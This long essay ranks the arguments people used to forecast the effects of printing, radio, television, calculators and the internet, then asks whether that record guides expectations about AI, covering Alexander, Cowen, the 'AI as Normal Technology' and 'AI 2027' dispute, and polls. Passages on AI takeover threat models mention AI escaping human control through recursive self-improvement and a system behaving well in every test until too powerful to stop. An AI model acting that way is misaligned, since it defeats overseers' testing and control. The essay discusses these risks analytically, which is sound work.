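An hour with a new device usually replaces an hour of something else, and critics and enthusiasts disagree about whether the lost activity was worth more. White correctly predicted that distant sounds and images would fill more of people's days. The NCTM made the enthusiasts' argument for calculators, hoping that time saved on long calculations could go to reasoning, and pupils did get somewhat better at solving problems. Woodford predicted that radio would reduce thinking and conversation, Van Horne that television would replace book reading, and Stoll that the internet would isolate people, but it is still undecided whether they were right.

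Those three critics assumed the new medium would push out some of the best ways people spent their time. More often, it has replaced an older medium that served the same purpose. In the two Canadian towns, television took more time from radio than from anything else. The people Kraut's team followed watched less television as they went online, and people who quit Instagram moved to other apps. But replacing one medium with another can still do harm, as when Americans gave up newspapers for television and fewer of them voted.

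The argument is weaker when people can do two things at once. A family could listen to the radio while cooking or sewing, so four hours of listening a day did not take four hours away from other activities.

### A tool weakens the skill it replaces

The most famous early version of this argument is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC. Socrates tells a story in which the Egyptian god Theuth presents his inventions to King Thamus and recommends writing as "a recipe for memory and wisdom" (as translated in *Plato on Writing*). Thamus replies that writing "will produce forgetfulness", since people who rely on it will stop practicing their memory. He also tells Theuth that an inventor is too fond of his invention to judge what good or harm it will do. Many people could have made the same objection to Sarnoff.

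Thamus assumed that people who have the tool will stop practicing the skill and then lose it. Anyone who concludes from this that the tool is harmful must also believe that the skill is worth more than what the tool provides. According to Book and Frontani, people later made the same complaint about printing, which they feared would create ignorance because nobody would need to memorize important facts.

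Of the four predictions of this kind in the scoring sheets, three were wrong and one is undecided. Parents were wrong that calculators would destroy basic arithmetic, Van Horne was wrong that television would reduce literacy, and Marsh was wrong that television would make Americans less intelligent. Saxon's prediction about young children and number sense is undecided.

These fears mostly proved wrong because people kept practicing. Schools went on teaching children to read after their families bought televisions, and most pupils in the calculator trials had already spent years doing arithmetic on paper. The fourth graders, who were still learning written methods, did a little worse without their calculators. Thamus may have been right that skills fade without practice. His argument might predict better if a tool led schools to drop the practice altogether, which the calculator trials rarely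 tested.

He may also have been right about memory, since people who can look things up have less reason to learn them by heart. A defender of writing can reply that readers don't need to remember as much. Ralston made much the same point about pencil-and-paper arithmetic.

### The young are at special risk

People have worried about a long series of inventions because children are still developing, parents can't always see what their children are doing, and any harm may last for life. Orben quotes Sidonie Gruenberg of the Child Study Association, who wrote in 1935 that each new thing to enter the home had found parents "unprepared, frightened, resentful, and helpless". Her examples included the telephone, the automobile, comic strips and cheap paperbacks.

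Six predictions in the sheets depend on this argument, and none has proved right. The British critics were wrong that television would make children passive and that tiredness would harm their schoolwork. The other four predictions, one by Filippo, one by Preston and two by Haidt, are undecided.

The worry may still be justified despite that record. The Italian study of broadband and the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges both found harm to young people's mental health. Neither study covered young children, and both measured existing harm instead of testing a forecast.

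The main objection is that people who hold this view often keep it whatever the evidence. For example, a 1989 editorial in the journal *Pediatrics* warned professionals not to minimize television's effect on children just because the research lacked solid statistical support.

### Orben's cycle

Orben explains why these alarms keep returning and why scientists rarely settle them. She calls this four-stage pattern the Sisyphean cycle of technology panics, after the figure in Greek myth who had to push a boulder up a hill forever.

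1. **Panic creation.** People tend to think that a new technology will change everyone in the same way and that society can't control it. In one survey, 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop. People then link the new device to a trend that already worries them, such as youth crime, and editors, clergymen and politicians take up the cause.
2. **Political outsourcing.** Politicians gain by standing up for children against an industry, which is easier than dealing with inequality or poor schools. They ask scientists for answers, and the scientists gain funding and attention.
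3. **Wheel reinvention.** Scientists have no general theory of how technologies affect people, so they begin with the broadest question, whether the device harms children. Later they find that the answer depends on the child and the content, and that the children who already have problems may be the ones who use the device most.
4. **No progress, new panic.** Research moves too slowly to guide policy. A newer device then attracts the worry and the money, and the process begins again.

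In 1933, researchers studying films asked whether the effects depended on a child's sex, age and past experience, and by 1941 Herta Herzog was asking whether radio's effects depended on age. Yet researchers studying later technologies began by asking how the device as a whole affected children in general. Orben notes that researchers share a few ideas, such as displacement, but mostly use them to explain results they already have rather than to decide what to study next.

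Preston described children who listened to radio crime dramas in 1941, but nobody could have known before about 1960 whether the dramas had done them lasting harm. By then most American homes had a television, and hardly anyone was still asking about radio. Researchers also lose their comparison group as a technology spreads. Himmelweit's team could still find thousands of children without a television, but Kraut's team lost its control group when nearly everyone in it went online within six months.

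The policy can also outlast the evidence for it. In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for children's maladjustment, and Orben writes that Wertham's work was instrumental in passing laws that restricted them. Youth violence remained a problem, and people later blamed it on video games and music lyrics.

The cycle fits best when the technology changes quickly, people use it at home, and they disagree about what counts as harm. It doesn't describe the dispute over calculators. The device hardly changed and both sides accepted the same tests, so researchers tested it in much the same way for decades and could pool their results.

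### The technology has a built-in tendency

Some people argue that society will take on the properties of a technology, whoever uses it. For example, they expect a technology that connects people to make society more connected, and a decentralized one to make society more decentralized. This was the most common argument in the sheets and one of the least successful. Of the 14 predictions based on it, two came true, nine failed and three are undecided.

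The failed predictions include the promises of peace or harmony from Marconi, Carty, Harbord and Negroponte, Carty's prediction of a common language, and Harbord's hope that logic would replace mob feeling. Barlow wrongly predicted that governments would fail to control the internet, Ghonim that it would liberate societies such as Egypt, and Gladwell that networks of acquaintances would not bring people into risky protests. *Imagining the Internet* (2005), a compendium of predictions, lists world peace and the paperless society among the forecasts of the early 1990s. Three predictions are undecided. Kaempffert predicted that radio would make Americans feel and think more alike, White that images would come to seem more real than life, and Zuckerberg that sharing would make governments more responsive.

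The two successful predictions were much narrower. Sarnoff argued that a medium with pictures would reward candidates' looks, and Gladwell argued that networks without leaders would have trouble agreeing on strategy. Both inferred an effect directly from a property of the technology. The promises of peace relied on more assumptions. Carty had to assume that nations fight because they are suspicious of one another, that conversation removes suspicion, and that people would use radio for conversation more than for propaganda.

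German radio is the strongest evidence against the argument, because broadcasts first reduced the Nazi vote and then increased it, with nearly the same transmitters and audience. Printing is another example. *Everything happens so much* summarizes the political scientist Benedict Anderson's view that printing helped to create modern nations only through its "half-fortuitous, but explosive, interaction" with capitalism and Europe's many languages. If Anderson is right, someone who knew everything about the press in 1450 but nothing about booksellers could not have predicted nationalism.

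Still, technologies make some uses easier than others. Cees Hamelink, quoted by Orben, observed that a gun barrel can stir tea but is better at killing. Barlow may also have been right that the internet makes censorship harder, but he wrongly assumed that no government would make the effort.

### Whoever controls it decides its effect

People who make this argument assume that a technology can serve opposite purposes and that those in charge will use it to serve their own interests. Four of the eight predictions of this kind came true. Jarres warned that political broadcasts could sway the masses, Murrow warned that the networks' schedules would insulate viewers from public affairs, and Morozov warned that authoritarian governments would use social media for their own ends. Putnam expected that the internet would not restore civic life unless people chose to use it that way. Matheson's prediction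 about radio, Sunstein's about filtering and Ghonim's from 2015 are undecided.

Predicting that control of a technology will matter is much easier than predicting who will have it. The bishops who promised uniform worship were wrong because they expected to be the ones in control, and Jarres distrusted the wrong broadcasters.

Some effects of a technology don't depend much on who controls it. Book prices, for example, fell whether the printer was Catholic or Lutheran. A forecaster who says that the outcome depends on how people use a technology also runs a smaller risk of being wrong than one who predicts how they will use it.

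### It resembles an earlier technology

Forecasters who argue by analogy assume that a new technology is like an old one in the respects that matter, so its effects will be similar. Sarnoff based his predictions about television on radio. He was right that television would become families' main source of entertainment and news, but wrong that it would do for drama and painting what he thought radio had done for opera. Dewar used the history of printing to predict that the internet would have effects throughout society, and it did. He also predicted that its unintended effects would outweigh the intended ones, which is still undecided.

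Comparing a new technology with an established one can lead forecasters to ask the wrong question. In 1876 William Orton, the president of Western Union, turned down an offer to buy Bell's telephone patents for $100,000, according to American Heritage. His company had 185,000 miles of telegraph wire and was sending nearly 20 million messages a year, and the telephone looked like a toy by comparison.

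In *Asking the wrong questions*, Evans describes a 1990 forecast by the research firm TeleGeography. The firm correctly expected that people would have computers at home that sent data across borders over a network. But it thought of this as a new use for the telephone network, so it expected international calls over telephone circuits to increase. Today the internet carries the phone calls instead. Evans also writes that his grandfather published a story about a worldwide computer network in 1946, but in the 1950s could not imagine why his own daughter wanted to work.

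### The Church and the press

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist at Princeton, thinks that early debates about a technology go wrong in regular ways. She explained why in *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, an invited talk at the machine learning conference NeurIPS on December 2, 2025 (AI and Society Lab at Princeton, *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA*, 2025).

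Tufekci argues that people judge a new technology by the wrong standard because they picture it as a better version of something they already have. According to Yin's notes, also titled *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, Tufekci added that people think about replacing one thing at a time instead of what happens at scale, and that they assume the powerful will stay in control.

Her main historical example is printing. According to Klenske's *Why Everyone is Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI* (2025), she told radiologists the same week that the Catholic Church had expected the printing press to produce more Latin Bibles, preserve the faith and sell more indulgences. Instead, Luther and others used it to mass-produce pamphlets in the languages people spoke.

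The example fits the bishops who promised uniform worship. It fits less well for Berthold, who warned about German translations of scripture 32 years before the Ninety-Five Theses, or Filippo, who warned about Italian ones. The Church was right that it would get its service books and indulgences, but it failed to consider how its opponents would use printing presses.

Tufekci blames the upheaval that printing caused for religious wars that, she says, killed proportionally more people than all other major wars and pandemics since combined. This overstates both the death toll and printing's role. The figure in Yin's notes, about a third of the population, is for Germany alone, and rulers had reasons for fighting besides what their subjects had read.

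She has better support for her claim that technologies have their largest effects by making it cheap and easy to do on a large scale what people can already do and want to do. Critics had written against the Church long before Gutenberg, but none could have circulated ten million pamphlets in twelve years.

### Who forecast well

According to Book and Frontani, Pool found it hard to identify what the better telephone forecasters had in common, but the best forecasts came from people who considered the technical and market questions together. Few of the forecasters he studied had analyzed the market at all.

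Technical knowledge alone was not enough to predict well. Elisha Gray came within hours of beating Bell to the patent office, but in 1875 he had written that the talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present". Lee de Forest, a pioneer of radio, thought in 1926 that television might be technically feasible but was a commercial impossibility. Marconi made the opposite mistake with wireless power, which people would have bought but no one could supply.

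Pool's finding may explain why the argument from cheapness predicted so well. To use the argument properly, a forecaster has to know what will become cheaper, which is a technical question, and who will want more of it, which is a market question.

Luu reached a similar conclusion by grading futurists. Michio Kaku was right 3 percent of the time and Patrick Dixon 10 percent, not far from Kurzweil's score. Luu thought the weakest forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject and knew little about the details. Kurzweil's big idea was that progress accelerates. In 2001 he wrote that human life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade. Luu found that the annual gain at the time was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the trend was not accelerating.

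Pessimists predicted no better in a quick check. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. When they didn't, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

By contrast, the software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions right. They were about his own industry, mostly five to ten years ahead. Luu was also impressed by the memos that Microsoft's leaders wrote about the internet in the 1990s, though the memos were too vague about dates to grade. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his settled bets, but he mostly bets against other people's rash claims, a method that can't identify a big change until it is nearly certain.

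The successful forecasters Luu hand-picked were also predicting products and companies more than society. Accuracy depends heavily on the subject. Among the technical fields in Wise's study, the share of accurate forecasts ranged from 18 percent for housing to 78 percent for the most accurately forecast field, according to *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. Some of a forecaster's apparent skill may come from choosing an easy subject.

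### A ranking

The table ranks the seven arguments by how well they predicted particular changes, without regard to whether those changes were good.

| Rank | Argument | Right | Wrong | Undecided | How forecasters most often go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What becomes cheap will be done more | 7 | 1 | 0 | They overestimate how many people want it |
| 2 | Whoever controls it decides its effect | 4 | 1 | 3 | They misjudge who will be in control |
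| 3 | Time for it comes from something else | 2 | 0 | 3 | They misjudge what people will give up |
| 4 | It resembles an earlier technology | 2 | 1 | 1 | They miss a difference that matters |
| 5 | The young are at special risk | 0 | 2 | 4 | They expect harm to children in general |
| 6 | A tool weakens the skill it replaces | 0 | 3 | 1 | They assume that practice will stop |
| 7 | It has a built-in tendency | 2 | 9 | 3 | They overlook people with other aims |

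The order is partly a matter of judgment. The argument about time ranks third, even though none of its predictions failed, because only two of them can be settled. The arguments about skills and the young had no successful predictions, but they rank above the argument about built-in tendencies because two or three failures are much weaker evidence against an argument than nine.

The evidence is thin throughout, because only 34 of the predictions in the table can be settled. Moving one of them to a different argument could change the order of the middle ranks. If Van Horne's claim about literacy were counted under displacement, for example, the argument about time would have two predictions right and one wrong, the same record as the comparison with earlier technologies.

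The most reliable result in the table is the gap between the top and the bottom. If each forecast had an even chance of being right, forecasters using the argument from cheapness would get at least seven of eight right about one time in 28, and people arguing from built-in tendencies would get no more than two of eleven right about one time in 31.

Both calculations overstate the evidence, because the predictions are not all independent and were sorted after their outcomes were known. Five of the seven successful predictions based on cheapness concern printing, and three of those five are about the spread of the Reformation. Four of the nine failed predictions based on built-in tendencies were that a technology would bring peace or harmony. Knowing the outcomes makes it easy to find a sound argument behind a prediction that came true.

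## Whether the past record applies to AI

The record of earlier predictions is a guide to AI only if AI resembles printing or television in the ways that mattered. People who want to calm fears about AI usually assume this resemblance. Some point out that earlier alarms were false. Others say that nobody can foresee the effects of AI because nobody foresaw those of printing, or that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and will change society as gradually.

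### The coffeepocalypse

In 2024 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, examined an argument he kept encountering, that AI won't cause a disaster because the disasters people once feared from coffee, overpopulation or global cooling never came. He called the latest version of this argument the "coffeepocalypse".

One false alarm shows only that alarms can be false, so it doesn't follow that fears about AI are wrong. Alexander compared the argument to saying that since somebody once wrongly thought halibut weren't fish, AI must be a fish. He then looked for a premise that would repair it. "Most technologies turn out well" doesn't fit, since people make the same argument about overpopulation, which isn't a technology. "Predictions of mass death always fail" is false, and he gave the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as counterexamples.

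A better argument is that people usually worry too much about new technologies. Alexander wrote that to establish this, someone would have to show that false alarms are more common than ignored dangers such as tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. He thought that nobody had done so and that it might be impossible. Hansen and Tickner's list of 88 disputed warnings is a partial attempt, but it doesn't help the argument much, because at most about half of the warnings that have been settled were false and the list leaves out dangers that nobody warned about.

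Alexander found the same weakness in an argument from his own side. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about AI, often recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to start one. The story shows that an expert can be wrong to call something impossible, but it is no more evidence that superhuman AI is possible than the coffee example is evidence that AI is safe.

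People raise alarms about nearly every new technology, so an alarm about AI is weak evidence that AI will do more harm than good. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of 200 major technologies do more harm than good, and that people raise alarms about all 20 and about 95 percent of the other 180. An alarm would then raise the probability that a technology does more harm than good from 10 percent to only about 10.5 percent.

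| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Beneficial | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| All | 191 | 9 | 200 |

Of the 191 technologies that caused alarm, 20 were harmful, or 10.5 percent. Before hearing any alarm, we would have said 10 percent. In general, an alarm multiplies the odds of harm by

P(alarm | harmful) / P(alarm | beneficial) = 1 / 0.95 ≈ 1.05

where P(alarm | harmful) is the share of harmful technologies that people greet with alarm.

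So the alarm barely raises the probability of harm. Someone who gave AI a 40 percent chance of doing more harm than good should raise that to 41 percent. Anyone who concludes from the example of coffee that AI is probably safe is relying on a low starting estimate of harm. The six technologies don't justify a low estimate, at least for outright disaster, because they are consistent with a rate as high as 39 percent.

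Some kinds of warning are better evidence of harm than others. If people had given a particular kind of warning about 60 percent of harmful technologies but only 20 percent of beneficial ones, that warning would triple the odds that a new technology was harmful, raising a 10 percent probability to 25 percent. Some warnings about AI are unusual because they come from people who build it and predict human extinction. Sinha (2026) reports in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that in September 2026 a researcher who had publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic warned that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Marconi and Sarnoff said nothing like that about their products. But there are too few earlier warnings of this kind to show how often they come true, and companies may gain by making their products sound powerful.

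Sinha also counts at least one such wave of fear a year since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. These waves mostly repeat one forecast, so counting them as several false alarms would be a mistake. If the forecast's deadline is 2030, nobody can mark it wrong in 2026.

### Cowen's plunge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, uses the example of printing to make a different argument in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023).

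1. When printing and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea of the changes they would bring, and nobody can predict the long-run effects of AI either.
2. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely, including the one in which AI destroys humanity.
3. The world can't stay as it is in any case, because a long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending.
4. Printing was worth having despite the religious wars and the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and AI also offers immense benefits.
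5. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen adds that destruction is easier to describe than creation, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He supports work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and has helped fund it.

The first premise is too strong. Berthold and Filippo both foresaw that ordinary people would leave the Church's teaching, and Perotti foresaw that presses would spread errors. Cowen's claim about where such changes lead is better supported. For example, nobody quoted in the printing sheet expected a manual for witch trials. But a person can sometimes predict a particular failure without knowing a technology's long-run effects, as Perotti did.

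Cowen is also not fully agnostic. He writes that he expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, even though he says nobody can forecast this.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, using "safe uncertainty fallacy" for the reasoning "we have no idea what will happen, therefore it will be fine". He argued that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, people would not conclude that it was harmless just because they could not say what it would do.

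He also objected to inferring that each outcome is unlikely because many are possible. Someone could list a hundred things the aliens might want, from trade to missionary work, and give extinction a 1 percent chance. By thinking of another hundred, they could cut that to half a percent. The estimate would then depend on how many possibilities they could think of.

Past frequencies can't settle how risky AI is, because the estimate depends on which past events are counted. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions since agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But about a dozen times, Alexander says, a more intelligent species has replaced the one it came from, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. The second comparison is strained, since those earlier species evolved into their successors instead of building them. Alexander's point is that anyone who prefers one comparison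 has to argue for it, and Cowen doesn't.

Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance, which is to assign 50 percent, fails for a similar reason. If it is applied separately to whether AI will kill everyone, rule over survivors, or do neither, the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 150 percent. Alexander doesn't rely on the rule for his own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, which was 33 percent.

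Cowen's case is stronger if we read it as a comparison between two courses of action. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the United States goes ahead with AI. If it holds back, the chance might still be 8 percent, because other countries would build AI anyway and American AI would not be available to help against other dangers. Holding back would then reduce the risk by only two percentage points and give up most of the benefits. This version of the argument depends mainly on the third premise, and ignorance matters because we don't know the effects of stopping either.

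But the argument then depends on whether governments could lower the risk by more than two points. Cowen gives this a few lines, arguing that countries that can't revive the World Trade Organization or stop the war in Ukraine won't cooperate on AI. He also says little about going ahead more slowly, or with much more of the safety work he supports.

In March 2020 Cowen described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Base-raters" expected little to happen, because most of the time the world doesn't change quickly. "Growthers" focused on the rising curve of infections. He was unsure who was right but leaned toward the growthers, who soon proved right. His critics quote the passage in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* to argue that a reassuring past is weak evidence when a mechanism for disaster is already visible. This is one example, chosen by people whose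 argument it supports, and they acknowledge that other scares came to nothing. But they use it only to argue that uncertainty is no reason to assume safety.

### The normal-technology dispute

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case that AI belongs with earlier general-purpose technologies. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which they consider transformative.

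"AI as Normal Technology" starts from the claim that a technology changes society only after several slow steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organizations rearrange their work. Electricity barely affected productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners redesigned their factories around production lines.

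They also claim that people can keep control at each of these steps, because an organization gives a machine important work only after it has done well at less important work. If a robot broke traffic laws because someone had asked it to fetch paperclips quickly, for example, it would be sent back for repair before anyone trusted it with more. They conclude that the effects of AI will be large but gradual, and that societies can deal with the harms by regulating, monitoring and strengthening their defenses.

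The essay calls catastrophe from misaligned AI (AI that acts against its developers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for instance, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. The essay puts nuclear war in a different category because research can't remove the uncertainty about it.

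The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Alexander has contributed to, replied in 2025. It had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, improves very quickly and may escape human control. The group's main objection is that the slow steps matter little if the first important user of AI is the laboratory that makes it. A laboratory is lightly regulated and already knows how to use its newest model. If that model speeds up research, the next one will be better and speed it up further. This is called recursive self-improvement. The group expected it to begin within two to ten years, so very powerful systems might exist before most companies had reorganized around today's.

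The reply also rejected the category of speculative risk. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16 percent or less, and another quarter at 40 percent or more. The reply seems right that the risks from AI and nuclear war differ only in degree, though the essay is also right that there is much less experience to draw on for AI.

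Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answered that improving a model's design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. They added that they had never used "normal" to mean predictable. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, had forecast in 2021 how AI would develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor called his technical predictions eerily accurate but said his predictions about society were mostly wrong in direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. Wise had found the same difference between technical and social predictions in forecasts from before 1940.

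In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI is a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that do almost everything as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. They also agreed that AI would not be normal if people built and deployed such systems within a decade, and that nobody has solved alignment. The three *AI 2027* forecasters who signed gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, while Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect it soon.

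The two sides mostly agree about the history of electricity but disagree about what AI will be able to do. Studying earlier technologies such as radio can't settle that disagreement, which greatly limits what history can contribute. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) makes the same point, arguing that the whole dispute comes down to whether AI will cover the full range of human ability.

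Early evidence on self-improvement favored the slower view. By May 2026 the *AI 2027* forecasters had judged that events were moving at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted. A writer for the AI newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the more important figure was how much AI was speeding up its own development, which the forecasters estimated at only 17 percent of what they had expected. But a process that feeds on itself can start slowly, so this doesn't rule out self-improvement later. In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously, but he doesn't think any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

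The journalist Derek Thompson agrees that AI's effects on jobs have so far looked like those of earlier technologies, but he considers its risks abnormal because even developers don't know what a new model will be able to do. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reply in *AI as Normal Technology* that such limits would take great effort to enforce and would not last. The campaign against the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it worked as well as it did because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they say rival states can match the leading models within months. They prefer to spread defenses throughout society.

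They also concede that their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organization to change its habits. This is a large exception, because the history of electricity may be a fair guide to AI's effect on offices but a poor one to its use by criminals.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*, doubts that past technologies were normal in any comforting sense. He builds on the statistician Cosma Shalizi's view that the Industrial Revolution was the kind of runaway transformation that people now expect from AI. Farrell argues that new technologies spread slowly because they require deep social changes, and people fight over who will benefit. If he is right, a close resemblance between AI and electricity would be a reason to expect decades of conflict.

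### Where AI may differ

Whether AI is comparable to earlier technologies depends mainly on how fast it spreads, whether it can act on its own, whether people can undo its effects, and whether anyone would survive a disaster to record it.

The six technologies spread at very different speeds, from generations for printing to a few years for social media. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay treats social media as a case where regulators acted slowly and the harms were hard to trace. So a technology can be normal in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense and still spread too fast for the institutions that are supposed to manage it.

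The two sides measure the speed of AI adoption differently. Narayanan and Kapoor emphasize how much people use it, noting that in August 2024 generative AI took up at most 3.5 percent of American working hours, although 40 percent of adults had used it. The AI Futures Project answers that the most eager users determine the pace, such as doctors who consult a chatbot without asking their hospital. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still found in November 2026 that people were adopting these tools "in the most normal way imaginable".

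AI differs more clearly from the six in its ability to act. A radio transmitter had no goals, and its worst effects came from people who chose what to broadcast. Forecasters who asked who would control a technology did fairly well, but they could assume that somebody would. AI Futures Project likens the difference to the one between computer security and espionage. Someone protecting an email account can assume the spam filter isn't plotting against them, but a spy agency can't assume that about its own staff.

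The 2025 joint statement said that AI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI. Six months later, Kapoor, Narayanan and several colleagues wrote that evidence was mounting that agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) could already do so on certain kinds of work. This evidence weakens the assumption that AI will remain a tool that works only while someone is using it, though it doesn't mean the agents have aims of their own.

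People could reverse some of the earlier changes. Many American farm families gave up or lost their telephones after 1920, and a teacher can collect the calculators at the end of a lesson. Other changes were harder to undo. Berthold's censors couldn't recall the German Bible, and students who wished TikTok didn't exist were still better off using it while everyone else did. Narayanan and Kapoor want engineers to design AI systems so that people can undo what the systems do. That would help with a mistaken payment, but not with a model its developer has published for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

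The last difference is that no one would be left to record a disaster that ended humanity. The 39 percent limit assumes that someone would be around to count a disaster, so it doesn't cover this kind. If each major technology had a 50 percent chance of ending humanity, only one world in 64 would survive six of them, and historians there would look back on six technologies and no extinctions, as we do. Survivors would see the same record whatever the risk had been. Our survival may still be some evidence that the risk was low, since worlds with low risks are more likely to have survivors, but philosophers disagree about how strong that evidence is.

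Disasters with survivors leave records, which provide indirect evidence about extinction. If some technologies could kill everyone, we would expect others to have killed a large share of some population. At least one did, since European ships carried diseases to the Americas that probably killed most of the people there, and most of the written accounts come from the Europeans. One such catastrophe among Alexander's hundred inventions would be consistent with a true rate of up to just under 5 percent, and extinction should be rarer.

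That reasoning works only if smaller AI disasters would come before larger ones. That might not happen if a system behaved well in every test until it was too powerful for anyone to stop.

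## Judging early claims about AI

Pollsters now ask Americans every few months what they expect from AI. Nobody did this when printing or radio was new, so the early opinions we have about those technologies come mostly from prominent people. The AI polls cover the whole country, but the answers depend heavily on the question.

### What people expect

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and, by the end of October, 1,013 AI experts who had written papers for or presented at AI conferences, 21 of which were used to find them. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* reports whether each group thought AI's impact on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative, so each answer predicts the direction of the impact within a set period. Among the experts, 56 percent expected a positive impact and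 15 percent a negative one, compared with 17 percent and 35 percent of the public.

The experts' greater knowledge of AI may not explain the gap between them and the public. They also make their living from AI, and 76 percent expected it to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public. Experts at private companies were somewhat more hopeful than those at universities (63 to 55 percent). Male experts were far more hopeful than female ones (63 to 36 percent), which suggests that expertise alone doesn't determine how hopeful someone is. Wise's study of older forecasts found that general technical knowledge was at best weakly related to accuracy, which is another reason for caution.

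A question that allows only one answer also hides how likely people think the other outcomes are. Someone who gives AI an 80 percent chance of doing great good and a 10 percent chance of killing everyone would probably tell Pew "positive". In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues instead asked each researcher to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes of AI that outperforms people at every task, from extremely good to extremely bad. About 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of them gave at least a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

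Later public polls are mostly gloomier than the 2024 one. Napolitan News Service (2025) asked registered voters whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked adults about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years. Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made people more excited or more concerned.

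| Poll | What people judged | Favorable | Unfavorable | Both, neither or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McClain and colleagues, experts, 2024 | Impact on the US over 20 years | 56% | 15% | 29% |
| McClain and colleagues, public, 2024 | Impact on the US over 20 years | 17% | 35% | 49% |
| Napolitan News Service, voters, December 2025 | Programs like ChatGPT, for America | 41% | 40% | 20% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, public, February 2026 | Impact on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% | 44% |
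| Pew Research Center, public, June 2026 | Own feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 52% | 37% |

A newspaper could use this table to report either that Americans are evenly split on AI or that they are against it by more than five to one. The results differ partly because Napolitan asked about programs people already use, while the February survey asked about the next two decades. Opinion can also change quickly. In July 2025, voters had told Napolitan that AI was good for America by 48 to 28 percent.

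In the best-known recent result, from September 2026, 64 percent of adults said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent said too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). This doesn't show whether they expect AI to do more good than harm, since a person can expect more good and still want it to come more slowly. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

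As with the internet, people expect AI to be better for them than for society. In February 2026, 31 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on them, and 40 percent expected one on society. Among adults, 30 percent said chatbots helped their productivity and 5 percent said chatbots hurt it.

### How people underestimated AI's growth

Forecasters have predicted the speed of AI progress badly, mostly by underestimating it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

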